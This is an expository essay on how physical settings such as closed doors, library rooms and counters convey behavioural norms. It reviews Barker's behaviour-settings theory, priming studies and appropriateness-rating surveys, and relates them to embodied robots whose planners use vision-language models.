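# How physical settings signal behavioural norms to embodied agents

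## What a scene can tell an agent about how to behave

People can tell from a physical setting how others expect them to behave in it. They lower their voices in a library, stop at a counter instead of walking behind it, and join the end of the line at a pharmacy, mostly without being told. Psychologists, anthropologists and students of architecture have asked for decades how people pick up these expectations. Robotics researchers now face a similar problem, because robots that move around homes, shops and streets are subject to the same unspoken expectations, and people who give robots tasks will seldom think to list those expectations.

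### A ball and a closed door

A robot is visiting a friend's house, and the friend asks it to help find his ball. The robot searches the living room and the kitchen without success, then comes to a closed bedroom door at the end of the hall. The friend didn't mention privacy, and the door has no lock, but most human guests would stop there and ask, or at least knock.

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes a version of this errand for simulated robots as one of eleven kinds of everyday task. The bedroom door is open and the ball is inside, so a robot that sees it can finish the errand from the hallway by pointing at the ball or telling the friend where it is. If the door is closed instead, the robot cannot see whether the ball is inside, and it has to open the door, knock, or go back and ask the friend a question.

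Some of the cues that keep a guest out of a room are visible. The door is shut, presumably by somebody, and perhaps the others in the hall are open. It is at the quiet end of the house, away from the rooms where the family receives people. A robot could record all of this with its camera and still walk in, because these cues amount to a rule only when the observer adds knowledge from outside the scene.

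An interviewee in *Privacy in the United States*, an article in the International Journal of Design, explained that he decides whom he opens the door to and how far into his home visitors may go. A guest who thinks this way treats each new room as off limits until the host offers it. If the host asks the guest to look for a ball, the guest may be unsure whether that includes permission to enter the bedrooms, and can ask.

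The robot must also know its own role. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, write a norm as a qualifier, such as "must" or "must not", applied to a role, an action, and an object or second role. The rule at the bedroom door would then be "must not (guest, enter, host's bedroom)". The camera image doesn't show who is a guest, so the robot has to match the abstract terms to the people and things around it, a step that Tomic and colleagues call grounding. They illustrate it with children who decide to play football in a meadow: two trees become the goalposts, the meadow the pitch, and a boy named Tom the goalkeeper. The children can agree on all this aloud before they start, but nobody explains the equivalent to the robot in the hallway. Its role also changes from house to house, since at home its owner may send it into every bedroom to vacuum.

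The meaning of a closed door can vary from place to place. The anthropologist Edward T. Hall reported in *The Hidden Dimension* (1966) that Americans took a closed door at home to mean "Do not disturb", while Germans routinely kept office doors closed and thought open ones sloppy. A robot that followed the American convention would wrongly conclude that everyone in a corridor of German offices wanted to be left alone. Hall also reported that an American who pokes his head into an office considers himself still outside it, but thought that in northern Germany he would already be intruding. He had learned this as a student in Colorado, when he stood on the doorstep of a studio talking to someone and a Prussian artist some fifty feet away inside came over to shout at him for entering without a greeting. These are one man's observations from more than half a century ago, and they generalise freely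 about whole nations, so they are poor evidence about German offices today. They do show how much an agent has to know about local customs to interpret a scene. If a robot opens a door a hand's breadth to look for the ball with its camera, that could count as either staying out or going in.

### What people do and what people approve of

A norm is a shared expectation about how to behave in a given situation. If a host privately hopes that nobody will sit in the blue armchair, a guest who sits there breaks no norm, because the expectation isn't shared. *EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well AI models understand norms in video clips, uses a narrower term, "physical social norms", for the expectations that govern conduct in shared environments. These include keeping out of private spaces, keeping a suitable distance from other people and helping to lift a heavy box.

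In ordinary speech, "norm" can mean either of two things, which *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) separates as the "is" and the "ought". A descriptive norm is what most people in a situation do, or what others believe they do. An injunctive norm is what most people in that situation approve or disapprove of. According to Cialdini and colleagues, the two also influence people differently. People copy what everyone does because they take it as evidence of what is sensible and copying saves thought, while they follow what everyone approves of to gain praise or avoid blame. The two are easy to confuse because people mostly do what others approve of.

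On a littered street, the descriptive norm (what people do) can conflict with the injunctive norm (what people approve of). A newcomer holding an empty crisp packet can reasonably conclude from the wrappers and cigarette ends on the pavement that people here drop their rubbish, so littering appears to be the descriptive norm. Yet most passers-by, if asked, would disapprove of littering, quite possibly including some who had littered on that very street. A newcomer told to "follow the local norm" would therefore not know whether to drop the packet or carry it to a bin.

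The closed bedroom door poses a milder version of the same problem. Family members may walk in and out all day. A robot that copied their most common behaviour would walk in too, and would be wrong, because the family's own behaviour doesn't show what it accepts from visitors. Counting what people do gives a descriptive norm for those people in their roles, but working out what a guest may do takes a further step that counting can't supply.

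### Four channels, and the people in the room

A scene cue is a perceivable feature of a physical setting that carries information about a norm. In *Local environments in a global context* (2006), the architecture scholar Amos Rapoport describes environments as systems of settings, each with rules and with cues that communicate those rules, well or badly. The cues come through four channels: the layout of a place and the objects in it, the kind of place people recognise it to be, traces of earlier conduct, and signs or markings.

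Layout includes walls, doors, counters and the arrangement of furniture. A shop counter separates the people who serve from the people who wait. Rows of chairs facing a lectern clearly indicate that the person standing there will do the talking. Some objects also control behaviour physically, rather than by conveying information. A locked door keeps out burglars and toddlers, while a closed but unlocked door keeps out only those who understand what it means and care about it.

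The kind of place is less tangible because no single object identifies it. People who see a bed, a wardrobe and a lamp recognise a bedroom, and they have expectations about who may enter a bedroom and when. In a furniture shop, customers lie down on the same bed in their coats because the shop is a different kind of place.

Traces are cues that people's earlier behaviour has left in a scene. John Zeisel's *Observing Physical Traces* covers marks that people leave without thinking, such as a path worn across a field, and changes they make on purpose, such as a curtain hung over an open doorway. An observer can begin to infer from these traces how people really use a place, which may differ from what its builders planned. Don Norman (2008) writes in *Signifiers, not affordances* that people find out how to behave by watching others or, when nobody is around, from the trails that others have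 left.

People use signs and markings to direct behaviour. Examples include a "Private" plate, a pictogram of a crossed-out telephone and the stripes of a pedestrian crossing. Of the cues in a scene, these come closest to stating the rule outright, though someone who has never learned the convention won't understand the stripes.

A real cue can work through more than one channel. The shut bedroom door is an object in a layout, belongs to a recognisable kind of room, and may be a trace of someone's earlier decision to close it. If it has a child's notice taped to it, it is also a sign. An onlooker who sees a guest stop in front of the door cannot tell which of these made the guest stop. Finding out requires an experiment that changes one of them and keeps the rest the same.

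What the people present do or say is a separate source of information. Rapoport distinguishes fixed features such as buildings, semi-fixed features such as furnishings and signs, and non-fixed features, meaning people, animals and vehicles. He groups them together because he is interested in the character of a place. To find out what the physical setting contributes, however, one has to hold the people constant. Unlike furniture, a friend can also frown, answer a guest's question or change his mind.

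Scene cues can be hard to separate from people's behaviour, because a robot's camera captures both in a single image. In a queue, for example, the way people stand one behind another is behaviour. The rope barrier and the footprints painted on the floor are scene cues, and they are still there after closing time.

### The machine in the hallway

An embodied agent is an AI system that perceives and acts in a physical or simulated space through a body, such as the robot looking for the ball or a software-driven character in a simulated house. The planner is the part of the agent that turns an observation and a goal into a sequence of actions. Developers now often use a vision-language model as the planner, which takes images and text as input and produces text. In Zhao and colleagues' set-up, the planner receives an image from the agent's viewpoint, a second version of the image with numbered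 objects so that it can refer to them, the goal in a sentence or two, and a list of available actions. It returns a sequence of actions from that list, such as moving to an object, opening a door, or saying certain words to a certain person. It does not control individual limb movements. The list also includes knocking, pointing and waiting, so a planner that sends the agent straight into the bedroom could have selected one of those actions instead.

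### Three questions to ask of a cue

Three questions about a cue are easily confused: whether it changes conduct, whether it carries true information about a norm, and whether an agent should follow the cue. Answering one does not settle the others.

A researcher can test whether a cue like litter changes behaviour by cleaning a pavement one day, scattering litter on it the next, and counting what passers-by drop each day. Even a perfectly informative cue can fail to change behaviour. Cialdini and colleagues argue that a norm should influence people mainly when something has drawn their attention to it, so an accurate notice that nobody reads may do nothing. The results also apply only to those observed. If litter leads people to litter, a planner built on a vision-language model might have absorbed the same tendency from human writing and pictures, or it might ignore the litter, and only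 a test of the planner can show which.

Cues can mislead. Norman describes a traveller who runs onto a railway platform, finds no train, and looks to see whether anyone is waiting. An empty platform suggests that the train has gone. This inference works well at a small station but badly at a busy one, where several trains share the platform, and Norman concludes that such cues are often useful but "of mixed reliability". Litter is also biased evidence, because an observer sees the wrappers people dropped but not the ones they pocketed, so a few careless people can make littering look like the custom on a street.

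Norman adds that the observer need not care whether anyone placed a cue on purpose, since a flag shows the direction of the wind whether or not it was put up to do so. For norms, though, intent seems to matter. A closed bedroom door indicates what the host wants if the host shut it to keep visitors out, but not if a draught blew it shut, and it looks the same from the hall in both cases. The guest who asks whether to go in is partly asking whether the host meant the door to be closed.

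Even a cue that is both effective and true does not settle what an agent should do. Rezaei and colleagues present their test as a descriptive measure of whether models understand the norms that people hold, and they decline to say what the norms should be. Someone who builds a robot has to decide what it should do, because it will do one thing or another. On the littered street, its builders would presumably want it to recognise that people there drop their rubbish, but still carry the wrapper to a bin. And if the robot in the hallway hears a heavy fall and then a groan behind the bedroom door, it should open the door, even though the closed door still correctly signals that the family does not want guests wandering in.

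## How places and activities fit together: Barker's behaviour settings

A guest who stops at a closed bedroom door is responding mainly to one object, but most places offer many more cues, and people usually handle them all at once. Customers in a chemist's shop know where to stand, whom to speak to and when to pay. The American psychologist Roger Barker concluded that studying objects and individuals separately would never explain such orderly conduct. His unit of study was the behaviour setting, a recurring pattern of activity together with the place, time and objects it fits.

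### Following children around a Kansas town

Barker had studied children in laboratories for more than a decade before he noticed how little he knew about the rest of their lives. While crossing rural Illinois by train, he realised that he could say almost nothing scientific about what people were doing in the small towns he passed. McGann, Lucas and colleagues (2024) retell the story in *People, places, things and communities*, their introduction to a theme issue of the Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B. They also credit Barker's wife and colleague, Louise Shedd Barker, who had trained as a marine ecologist at an institute that taught students to study organisms together with their surroundings.

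In 1947 Barker and his collaborator Herbert Wright opened a field station in Oskaloosa, Kansas, a town of about 800 people that they called "Midwest" in print. The station ran until 1973. Its early work centred on sixteen children. Observers took turns following a child through an ordinary day and wrote down what the child did and what other people said or did to the child. *Midwest and its children* (Barker and Wright, 1954) describes the results in plain language and great detail.

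Barker first assumed that the records would show the cause of each action just before the action itself, such as a mother calling before her child comes or a teacher saying "sit down" before a child sits. His team therefore counted how often children acted in line with what somebody had just said or done to them. Heft, Hoch and colleagues (2014) report in *Can the Identity of a Behavior Setting Be Perceived* that the figure was typically below half. Yet the children still behaved like pupils in class, customers in shops and worshippers in church, and most of the time nobody had just prompted them.

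The records also showed that one child's behaviour varied more from place to place than different children's behaviour varied within one place. Knowing that a girl was in an arithmetic class at half past ten was a better guide to what she was doing than knowing which girl she was.

The predictive power of settings is easy to overstate. McGann and colleagues call the setting the single best predictor of what a person is doing, though they add that this holds at "a coarse grain of analysis". *Behaviour settings as a way to order types of situations* ranks it "among the best predictors", which is the safer claim. A coarse comparison is almost bound to favour the setting, because dodge ball and a church service require such different movements that any two children playing dodge ball will look alike next to a child in a pew. Knowing the setting doesn't help much in predicting which pupil will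 volunteer an answer and which will sulk. Children also don't end up in settings at random. A shy child may avoid the dodge ball game, so part of what looks like an effect of the place may be a difference between the people who go there.

The count of prompts is also incomplete, since it covers only what happened immediately before the behaviour. A father who taught his son last year to whisper in church has influenced the boy's behaviour this Sunday, but the count would not include that influence.

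The team later extended its study from the children to the whole town. For two separate years it catalogued the town's settings, recording details such as how often each one occurred, how long it lasted, who attended and what kinds of action it involved.

### A library reading room, part by part

Every behaviour setting has a standing pattern of behaviour, something people do there repeatedly, whoever they are. It also has a milieu, Barker's word for the physical surroundings and objects. The pattern and the milieu have to fit each other, and Barker called this fit synomorphy, from Greek words for "together" and "shape".

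On a weekday in the reading room of a small public library, for example, the librarian unlocks the door at ten, switches on the lights and puts the day's newspapers on a rack. Readers come in, choose something, sit down and read. If they want help they go to the desk and ask in a low voice, and some of them borrow a book on the way out. Shortly before five the librarian warns the last readers, and they pack up. This standing pattern will be much the same next week, even if nearly all the readers are different people and a substitute is filling in for the librarian.

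The milieu includes the tables, chairs, lamps, shelves, desk, walls and door. It surrounds the activity (Barker's term is "circumjacent") and fits it in detail. The tables are a comfortable height for a seated adult to rest a book on, and wide enough for two people to open newspapers side by side. The lamps hang over the tables, not the aisles. The desk stands between the shelves and the exit, so borrowers pass it carrying their books. The walls shut out the noise of the street, and people start to lower their voices roughly where the walls begin.

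A setting usually contains several smaller places of action, which Barker called synomorphs, each with its own furniture and behaviour. In a library, the tables with their readers are one, and the desk with the librarian and borrowers is another. Di Rienzo, Myin and van Dijk (2024), in *Navigating the normativity of behaviour settings*, divide a school lesson the same way, into students listening at their desks and a teacher teaching at the front. Norms can differ between synomorphs a few metres apart. Borrowers may talk at the library desk, but the same conversation at a table would annoy people.

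A behaviour setting exists only while people keep up its pattern of activity. Segundo-Ortin and Kalis, in *Agency in Behavior Settings*, give the example of a shop. If nobody buys anything or restocks the shelves, the behaviour setting no longer exists, even though the building does. Likewise, the reading room at midnight is just a room with tables. On Tuesday evenings, when the chess club meets there, it may be a different setting.

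### One setting or two

Barker didn't want to leave it to taste whether two synomorphs, such as the chess club and the reading room, are one setting or two, so in *Ecological Psychology* (1968) he set out a procedure called the interdependence index. An observer rates how closely the two are connected in seven respects, from 1 for nearly complete overlap to 7 for none. The ratings add up to a score called K, which can range from 7 to 49. The two belong to a single setting if K is 20 or less, and are separate settings if it is 21 or more.

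Suppose an observer in the library gives the following ratings.

| What the observer rates | Reading tables and desk | Weekday reading and chess club |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the same people take part | 2 | 5 |
| Whether the same people are in charge | 1 | 7 |
| Whether they use the same space | 3 | 1 |
| Whether actions in one continue in, or affect, the other | 3 | 6 |
| Whether they happen at the same time or close together | 1 | 4 |
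| Whether they use the same or similar objects | 3 | 4 |
| Whether they involve the same kinds of action, such as talking or writing | 3 | 3 |
| **K** | **16** | **30** |

The tables and the desk count as one setting because one librarian runs both, they keep the same hours, and a reader who picks a book at a table checks it out at the desk. The chess club is a separate setting, even though it gets the closest possible rating for space. Its members are mostly different people, its secretary runs it without the librarian, and hardly anything that happens during the day affects the games. Barker could count the town drugstore as one setting by the same reasoning, although it had a soda fountain, a pharmacy and a variety department.

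The cut-off is a convention. If Barker had set it at 15, the library desk would have been a separate setting. The index also gives all seven ratings equal weight, so a shared leader counts for as much as a shared room, and the arithmetic doesn't justify this. Heft and colleagues describe interdependence as the degree to which a change in one part of a setting affects the other parts, which an observer can check. If the desk closes for a morning, readers' questions go unanswered, whereas if the chess club folds, the daytime readers may never hear of it.

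The distinction matters to a newcomer because the room looks almost the same on both occasions, but chess players may chat between games, whereas readers expect quiet. Someone who had learned how to behave there on a Tuesday evening would get it wrong on Wednesday morning, so the time would be a better guide than the furniture.

### What happens when people deviate, and when too few turn up

Suppose a reader answers his phone at the table. Other readers look up, and the librarian asks him to take the call outside. Barker called such efforts to bring an offender back into line deviation-countering. If the man keeps talking, the librarian can restore quiet by making him leave, which Barker called vetoing.

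People in a setting frequently correct themselves, as Segundo-Ortin and Kalis note, so others often don't have to intervene. The man with the phone may well hurry out before anyone has looked up. Di Rienzo and colleagues give the example of a student who arrives late for class, makes as little noise as possible and takes the first free seat instead of looking for a more comfortable one.

These reactions, such as a frown or a request to leave, are evidence of the injunctive norm, while the standing pattern shows only the descriptive norm. An observer who visits on a day when everyone behaves will see only the pattern, and may not be able to tell a rule from a habit. For instance, nearly all readers may sit facing the windows without minding if someone sits the other way.

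Barker also had a theory about how the number of people in a setting affects their behaviour. A baseball team needs nine players whether thirty people want to play or only eight. When a setting has fewer people than roles, which Barker called undermanning and later writers call understaffing, each person has to do more, including jobs they have no particular talent for. The others will press each member to turn up, and a team of eight has to coach a poor fielder whom a team with a waiting list could drop. Barker therefore expected people in understaffed settings to correct members and seldom remove them, and to let in newcomers whom a fuller group would reject.

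*Big School, Small School* (1964), by Barker and Paul Gump, compared Kansas high schools of different sizes. The large schools offered more activities, but fewer per pupil. Pupils in small schools were more likely to hold responsible positions, such as acting in the play rather than watching it. The comparison supports Barker's theory but doesn't prove it, since small rural schools differ from large ones in more than size. If Barker was right, the physical setting can't fully determine how strictly people enforce a norm. For example, the staff of a library that depends on two volunteers will probably tolerate one who chats at the desk.

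### What the furniture contributes

Barker's critics have complained that he described settings at the expense of the people in them. His theory explains why readers as a group are quiet, but doesn't explain well how a particular person who walks in works out what to do. Two other bodies of work help to explain this, and the physical surroundings play a rather different role in each.

James Gibson, a psychologist of perception, held that people see possibilities for action, which he called affordances, in the things around them. A chair affords sitting to an adult but perhaps only climbing to a toddler, because an affordance depends on the perceiver's body and abilities as well as on the object. It can also depend on society. Gibson's example was a postbox, which affords posting a letter only to people who can write and whose community has a postal service.

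Affordances don't amount to norms, however. A sturdy library table affords sleeping and dancing just as well as reading. Harry Heft, first author of the 2014 study, has tried to solve this by joining Gibson's idea to Barker's. In his account, the coordinated actions of many people produce the behaviour setting, and the setting in turn affects which affordances each person notices and uses. Individuals keep what he calls "selective control" over that selection. A reader sees the table as somewhere to put a book and probably never thinks of sleeping on it.

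The two ideas are hard to combine because affordances only make actions possible, while Barker held that settings coerce people. Heft drew on Edwin Hutchins's work on distributed cognition, which treats an aircraft's crew and instruments as a single system that, for example, remembers the safe landing speeds. Individual agency would then emerge within the larger system of the setting. Segundo-Ortin and Kalis object that this is circular, because pilots can already choose whether to follow the standard procedure or improvise, so the system presupposes the agency it was supposed to explain. They prefer the philosopher Victoria McGeer's idea that children learn from being held to account by others and eventually hold themselves to account. This seems a more promising explanation of why the man hurries out with his phone and knows he owes the other readers an apology, since he didn't learn that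 from the table and chairs.

Di Rienzo and colleagues doubt that people need to carry rules in their heads. They argue that norms exist in practices and situations, and that people act appropriately by responding to what the situation invites. The position is coherent, but watching people can hardly show whether it is right. A reader who has memorised "be quiet in libraries" and one who just responds to a quiet room will behave identically until something unusual happens.

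Amos Rapoport was more interested in what a place communicates. He distinguished fixed, semi-fixed and non-fixed features, and in *The Meaning of the Built Environment* (1982) he attached particular importance to the semi-fixed ones, such as the reading room's tables, lamps and newspapers, because people can alter them quickly to suit what they are doing. If the librarian pushes the tables against the wall and puts the chairs in rows, visitors will expect a talk. Rapoport also pointed out that a cue can fail because people don't notice it, don't understand it, or understand it but won't comply. Better design can help with the first two problems but can do little about the third.

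A shop counter shows how Gibson's account differs from Rapoport's. It affords climbing, since most adults could climb over it, but they stay on their own side because they have learned what a counter means. Much of the fit that Barker noticed in the library tables, by contrast, is bodily convenience, so a reader from a country without public libraries would still find them a good height for a book. The more a norm depends on meaning, the less a newcomer can work out from the shape of the objects.

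### How the theory has fared

In *Reclaiming behaviour settings*, Avram, Jones and colleagues (2024) reviewed about half a century of research that drew on Barker. They asked whether anyone still used his tools, how accurately later authors had explained his theory or applied his methods, and whether their work had added to the theory. McGann and colleagues report that one of the review's main conclusions is that the interdependence of the physical and the social, on which Barker insisted, is less apparent in this literature than it might be. They add that citations of Barker have been rising throughout this century, but researchers have been more enthusiastic about his theory than about his method.

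Later researchers who call a café a behaviour setting without measuring anything are using Barker's term, but they can't show whether the index identifies real units or whether place still predicts conduct better than personality does. The rise in citations is therefore poor evidence that the theory is correct.

There are practical reasons for the neglect. Fieldwork of this kind takes far more time than laboratory work, and even former members of the field station tended to take up other research when they moved to new institutions. Lucas (2024), in *A practitioner's field guide to the behaviour settings method*, observes that few people realise Barker left a method. The main guides are Barker's own book and Schoggen's *Behavior Settings* (1989), both of which Lucas describes as rather expensive.

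McGann and colleagues consider behaviour settings theory the best available account of the human behavioural environment, and think the Midwest team demonstrated the power of settings exhaustively. But they acknowledge that most of the original work took place in small and "strongly traditional" communities. The team compared Midwest with a second town, Yoredale, but evidence from these towns can't establish how well the theory predicts behaviour in places such as a large railway station, where thousands of strangers with different customs pass through in an hour.

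### The room or the people in it

We can't tell from Barker's records how much of a pattern of behaviour comes from the room. A girl in church in Midwest had a pew to sit in, but also a silent congregation around her and probably a parent beside her. To separate these influences, a researcher would have to change the people and keep the room, or the other way round, but the field station aimed to record ordinary life without interfering in it.

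People hold weddings in parks, raffles in churches and plays in classrooms. Heft and colleagues conclude from such cases that when the activity and the layout conflict, the activity usually determines what the setting is. But movement alone is not always enough to identify a setting. They showed students animations of real places with the furniture removed and only cylinders moving in place of people. The students easily recognised basketball, but rated the bank lobby about as likely to be an airport as a bank.

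Di Rienzo and colleagues' main study shows how hard it can be to separate the influences on behaviour, even in one room. One of the team spent three weeks in a laboratory where researchers were training people to control a virtual prosthetic hand. Everybody left their jackets and backpacks at the same table behind a screen. The table had no chair and plenty of open space underneath, which made it convenient for bags. But one of the researchers had also left his own jacket there, and at the first training session he told a trainee to use the same spot. The furniture, the researcher's jacket and his instruction all gave people reasons to use that table, and the observer could not tell which of them mattered.

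The physical place probably matters most when it makes other behaviour awkward, or when nobody else is there to copy. The first reader to arrive at ten o'clock, for example, has only the room to go by, while later readers can copy the people already there.

Barker's theory has more trouble explaining how settings change than why they stay stable. He explained their stability by a "programme", a schedule of what happens in the setting and in what order. Di Rienzo and colleagues repeat other researchers' objection that the programme takes for granted the history that produced it. *Convergently Emergent* also notes that political and social forces and traditions, which reach well beyond any one building, help to keep settings stable. Bammel and Sanches de Oliveira (2025), in *Scaling‑Up Behavior Settings*, illustrate the limits of the single setting with an imaginary Spanish priest called Pablo.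 During mass he speaks calmly and would never check the football score, but in a café afterwards he laughs, talks fast and looks at his phone. The two settings explain that difference, but to understand why he argues against assisted suicide in the café, where his friends all disagree with him, one has to know about the Catholic Church.

Phones have changed many settings without any change to the physical space. McGann and colleagues point out that a person can now take part in one setting in person and another on a screen, which may weaken the influence of both on their behaviour. In libraries, phones and laptops brought calls and online meetings into rooms designed for silent reading. After behaviour changed in this way, many libraries added doors and signs to separate rooms for talking from rooms for quiet study.

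People in the same setting may also view it very differently. Bammel and Sanches de Oliveira observe that the usual classroom rules about who may speak, and when, can encourage some students to take part and discourage others, depending on their background and on local expectations about gender. Lessons may still run smoothly for years, and a visitor could not tell from this stable pattern alone how many of the silent students were content with it.

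## How recognising a kind of place brings its norms to mind

Someone who enters an empty reading room alone will usually still close the door quietly. Nobody is there to copy or to disapprove, so she must already know the rule, and something about the room must have reminded her of it. Barker's work on behaviour settings describes the orderly conduct that results but explains little about how places remind people of rules. Psychologists have studied this by showing people pictures of places and recording what they do next, and by asking people what behaviour is appropriate in different places.

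### A picture of a library

The best-known experiments are by the Dutch social psychologists Aarts and Dijksterhuis (2003). In *The Silence of the Library*, they proposed that people store a norm as a link in memory between a kind of place and a way of behaving, such as "library" and "be quiet". They thought this link could change behaviour without the person deciding anything.

In the first experiment, fifty students each looked at a photograph for thirty seconds. One group saw the inside of a library and expected to go there afterwards. A second group saw the same library but only had to study the picture. A third saw a railway platform and expected to go to the station. No people appeared in the pictures, and the instructions never named the place. The students then saw strings of letters on a screen and pressed a key to say whether each was a real word. Four of the words were about silence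 (in translation, "silent", "quiet", "still" and "whisper"). People recognise a word faster when something related is already on their minds, so fast responses to these four would suggest that the picture had made the students think of being quiet.

Students who expected to visit the library recognised words related to silence in 524 milliseconds on average. Those who had only studied the library picture took 568 milliseconds, and those who expected to visit the station took 578. The three groups did not differ reliably on unrelated words.

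The second experiment measured behaviour. Sixty-nine students did the same picture task and then read ten words aloud into a headset microphone, supposedly to help design a communication system. Those expecting to visit the library spoke at 83.2 decibels, against 84.6 for those who had only looked at it and 84.5 for the station group. A listener would barely notice a difference of 1.4 decibels, and the men in the study were louder than the women by more than twice that amount.

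The third experiment tested table manners, using an expensive restaurant as the setting. Aarts and Dijksterhuis first timed how quickly each of 42 students linked a photograph of the restaurant with words such as "well-mannered". A month later they told some of the students that they would visit the restaurant and the others that they would visit the station, then secretly filmed everyone eating a crumbly biscuit. The restaurant group brushed crumbs off the table 1.8 times on average and the station group 0.6 times. Within the restaurant group, the students who had made the link fastest also cleaned up most. How often they had recently eaten in such places made no detectable difference. Aarts and Dijksterhuis concluded that people can learn a norm second-hand, for example from parents or the media, but the sample is too small to show that experience doesn't matter.

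Expecting to go was crucial in the first two experiments. Aarts and Dijksterhuis explain this by pointing out that people who are just passing a building don't need to follow its norms. Someone who walks past the library on the way to the cafeteria has no reason to whisper, and the norm becomes useful only when she means to go in. This is plausible, but the students who expected a visit may have spent their thirty seconds imagining it, and so deliberately thought about keeping quiet. The group that only studied the picture doesn't rule this out, because those students had no visit to imagine.

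### How far to trust the library experiments

The students spoke in a laboratory cubicle, where nobody needed them to be quiet. The experiment therefore tested whether a library norm can affect behaviour outside a library, which is a much stranger claim than the everyday one that it affects behaviour inside. People could still remember to lower their voices when they enter a library even if the stranger claim were false.

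There are reasons to doubt the stranger claim. The groups were small, with about 17 students each in the first experiment and 23 in the second. The main comparison in each of the three experiments had a p-value between 0.02 and 0.04, just below the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Three such narrow passes in a row can happen by luck, but they are also typical of a literature in which researchers publish only the analyses that worked.

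No independent laboratory seems to have published a direct replication. Largely the same team ran two further experiments with a library picture to test whether the effect depended on a person's tendency to conform (Aarts, Dijksterhuis and Custers, *Automatic Normative Behavior in Environments*, 2003). *Silence and Table Manners* (Joly, Stapel and Lindenberg, 2008) reported similar effects for libraries and restaurants, and that signs of human presence, such as a glass of wine on a table, made the norms more relevant. That paper can't count as support, because Wikipedia's article *Diederik Stapel* lists it among the retracted papers of its second author. Investigating committees concluded that Stapel had committed fraud in 55 publications (University of Groningen, *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion*, 2012).

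The library study also belongs to the research on behavioural priming, which has fared badly. The idea behind priming is that a brief reminder of a category makes people act in line with it without noticing. Aarts and Dijksterhuis built explicitly on two famous examples. In one, students who had read words associated with old age walked away more slowly. In the other, Dijksterhuis's own work, people who had thought about professors did better on trivia questions than people who had thought about football hooligans.

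Neither effect has held up. Scientific American's *Disputed Results a Fresh Blow for Social Psychology* described nine experiments that failed to reproduce the professor effect. In the later and larger *Registered Replication Report* on the same study, 23 laboratories tested 4,493 people and found practically no difference between the two groups. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) calculates that the studies of old age and walking published by 2012 were already compatible with anything from a very large effect to none, and notes that large preregistered studies have since failed to find one. It adds that psychologists used to publish a failed replication as the discovery of a new condition on which the effect depended. The expectation of a visit is a condition of this kind, although Aarts and Dijksterhuis gave a reason for it that makes sense independently of their data.

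These failures mostly concern the step from having an idea in mind to acting on it. The earlier step, from seeing a place to having the idea, resembles ordinary word association, which psychologists have reproduced many times. For example, people recognise "nurse" faster after reading "doctor". It is therefore a little surprising that merely looking at the library did not reliably speed up responses to the silence words, but with 17 students in a group, this result is weak evidence. The quieter voices and tidier tables are best treated as unconfirmed. People clearly know that libraries are supposed to be quiet, and there is a more direct way to measure that kind of knowledge.

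### Rating behaviours in situations

Price and Bouffard (1974), in *Behavioral appropriateness and situational constraint as dimensions of social behavior*, asked 52 students to rate how appropriate each of 15 behaviours would be in each of 15 situations, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The behaviours, such as talking, eating, belching and fighting, came from diaries that students had kept for a day. The situations included a church, a bus, a job interview and a football game.

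A small grid with invented ratings shows what can be calculated from such data.

| Invented ratings | Church | Bus | Football game | Average for the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 5 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Talk | 3 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Shout | 1 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| **Average for the situation** | **3** | **5** | **6** | **4.7** |

The average of a row indicates how acceptable a behaviour is in general, and the average of a column indicates how permissive a situation is. Price and Bouffard called the opposite of permissiveness "situational constraint". The church has the lowest column average here, so it is the most constraining of the three places.

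Shouting at a football game is rated 8, higher than the averages alone would give, because shouting suits a football game particularly well. Adding the average for shouting (3) to the average for the game (6) and subtracting the overall average (4.7) gives only 4.3. Statisticians call the difference of 3.7 an interaction. In the real data, behaviours, situations and interactions each accounted for a substantial part of the differences between ratings. An agent that had learned only which behaviours are generally rude and which places are generally strict would therefore make many mistakes.

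The interactions follow a pattern, however. *The Taxonomic Classification of Behaviors and Situations*, which also used ratings of this kind, sorted situations into four clusters by the behaviours that suited them, and behaviours into four clusters by the situations they suited. Some clusters of behaviour were appropriate only in certain clusters of situations. Someone who enters an unfamiliar place could therefore guess many of its norms from a similar place they already know.

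Almost fifty years later, Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova (2023), in *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States*, repeated the exercise with 555 Americans, 37 behaviours and the original 15 situations. They also asked participants to rate how loud, aggressive and pleasurable each behaviour was, from 1 to 5. These are some of the averages across all the situations.

| Behaviour | Appropriate (0–9) | Loud (1–5) | Aggressive (1–5) | Pleasurable (1–5) |
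|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 0.71 | 4.55 | 4.82 | 1.39 |
| Argue | 2.21 | 4.46 | 4.52 | 1.46 |
| Shout | 2.83 | 4.77 | 4.32 | 2.11 |
| Sing | 4.11 | 4.34 | 1.92 | 4.05 |
| Read | 5.28 | 1.32 | 1.15 | 4.32 |
| Laugh | 6.82 | 4.25 | 1.88 | 4.66 |
| Talk | 7.06 | 3.85 | 2.12 | 4.07 |

Laughing is nearly as loud as shouting but much more acceptable, presumably because it is friendly and fun. An index that combined a behaviour's loudness, its aggressiveness, the space it takes up and the pleasure it gives explained 62 per cent of the differences in acceptability between the 37 behaviours. People could therefore work out some everyday norms from how a behaviour affects bystanders, without memorising a rule for each place. Such averages have limits, though. Reading bothers hardly anyone but scores lower than laughing, probably because the situations include dates, family dinners and job interviews,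 where reading would mean ignoring someone.

### The same grid in other countries

In a 2011 study, Michele Gelfand and colleagues used a similar grid in 33 nations. They called a country "tight" if its norms were strong and people tolerated little deviance, and "loose" if its norms were weak and people tolerated more. Countries differed considerably in how much their everyday situations permitted.

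In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 15 behaviours in 10 situations from 25,422 people in 90 societies. The ratings varied far more between situations than between societies. Someone who moves abroad will usually find that an ordinary behaviour is about as acceptable on a bus there as it is at home.

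The survey also asked what might be wrong with each behaviour. People around the world largely agreed that kissing in a job interview is vulgar, that laughing out loud in a library is inconsiderate, and that reading a newspaper at the cinema makes no sense. Judgements of vulgarity hardly depended on the place, since the behaviour alone accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in how often people gave that objection, compared with only 40 per cent for inconsiderateness. An agent could therefore learn that cursing is vulgar without learning it separately for each place, but it would need to know where it was to tell whether laughing would disturb anyone.

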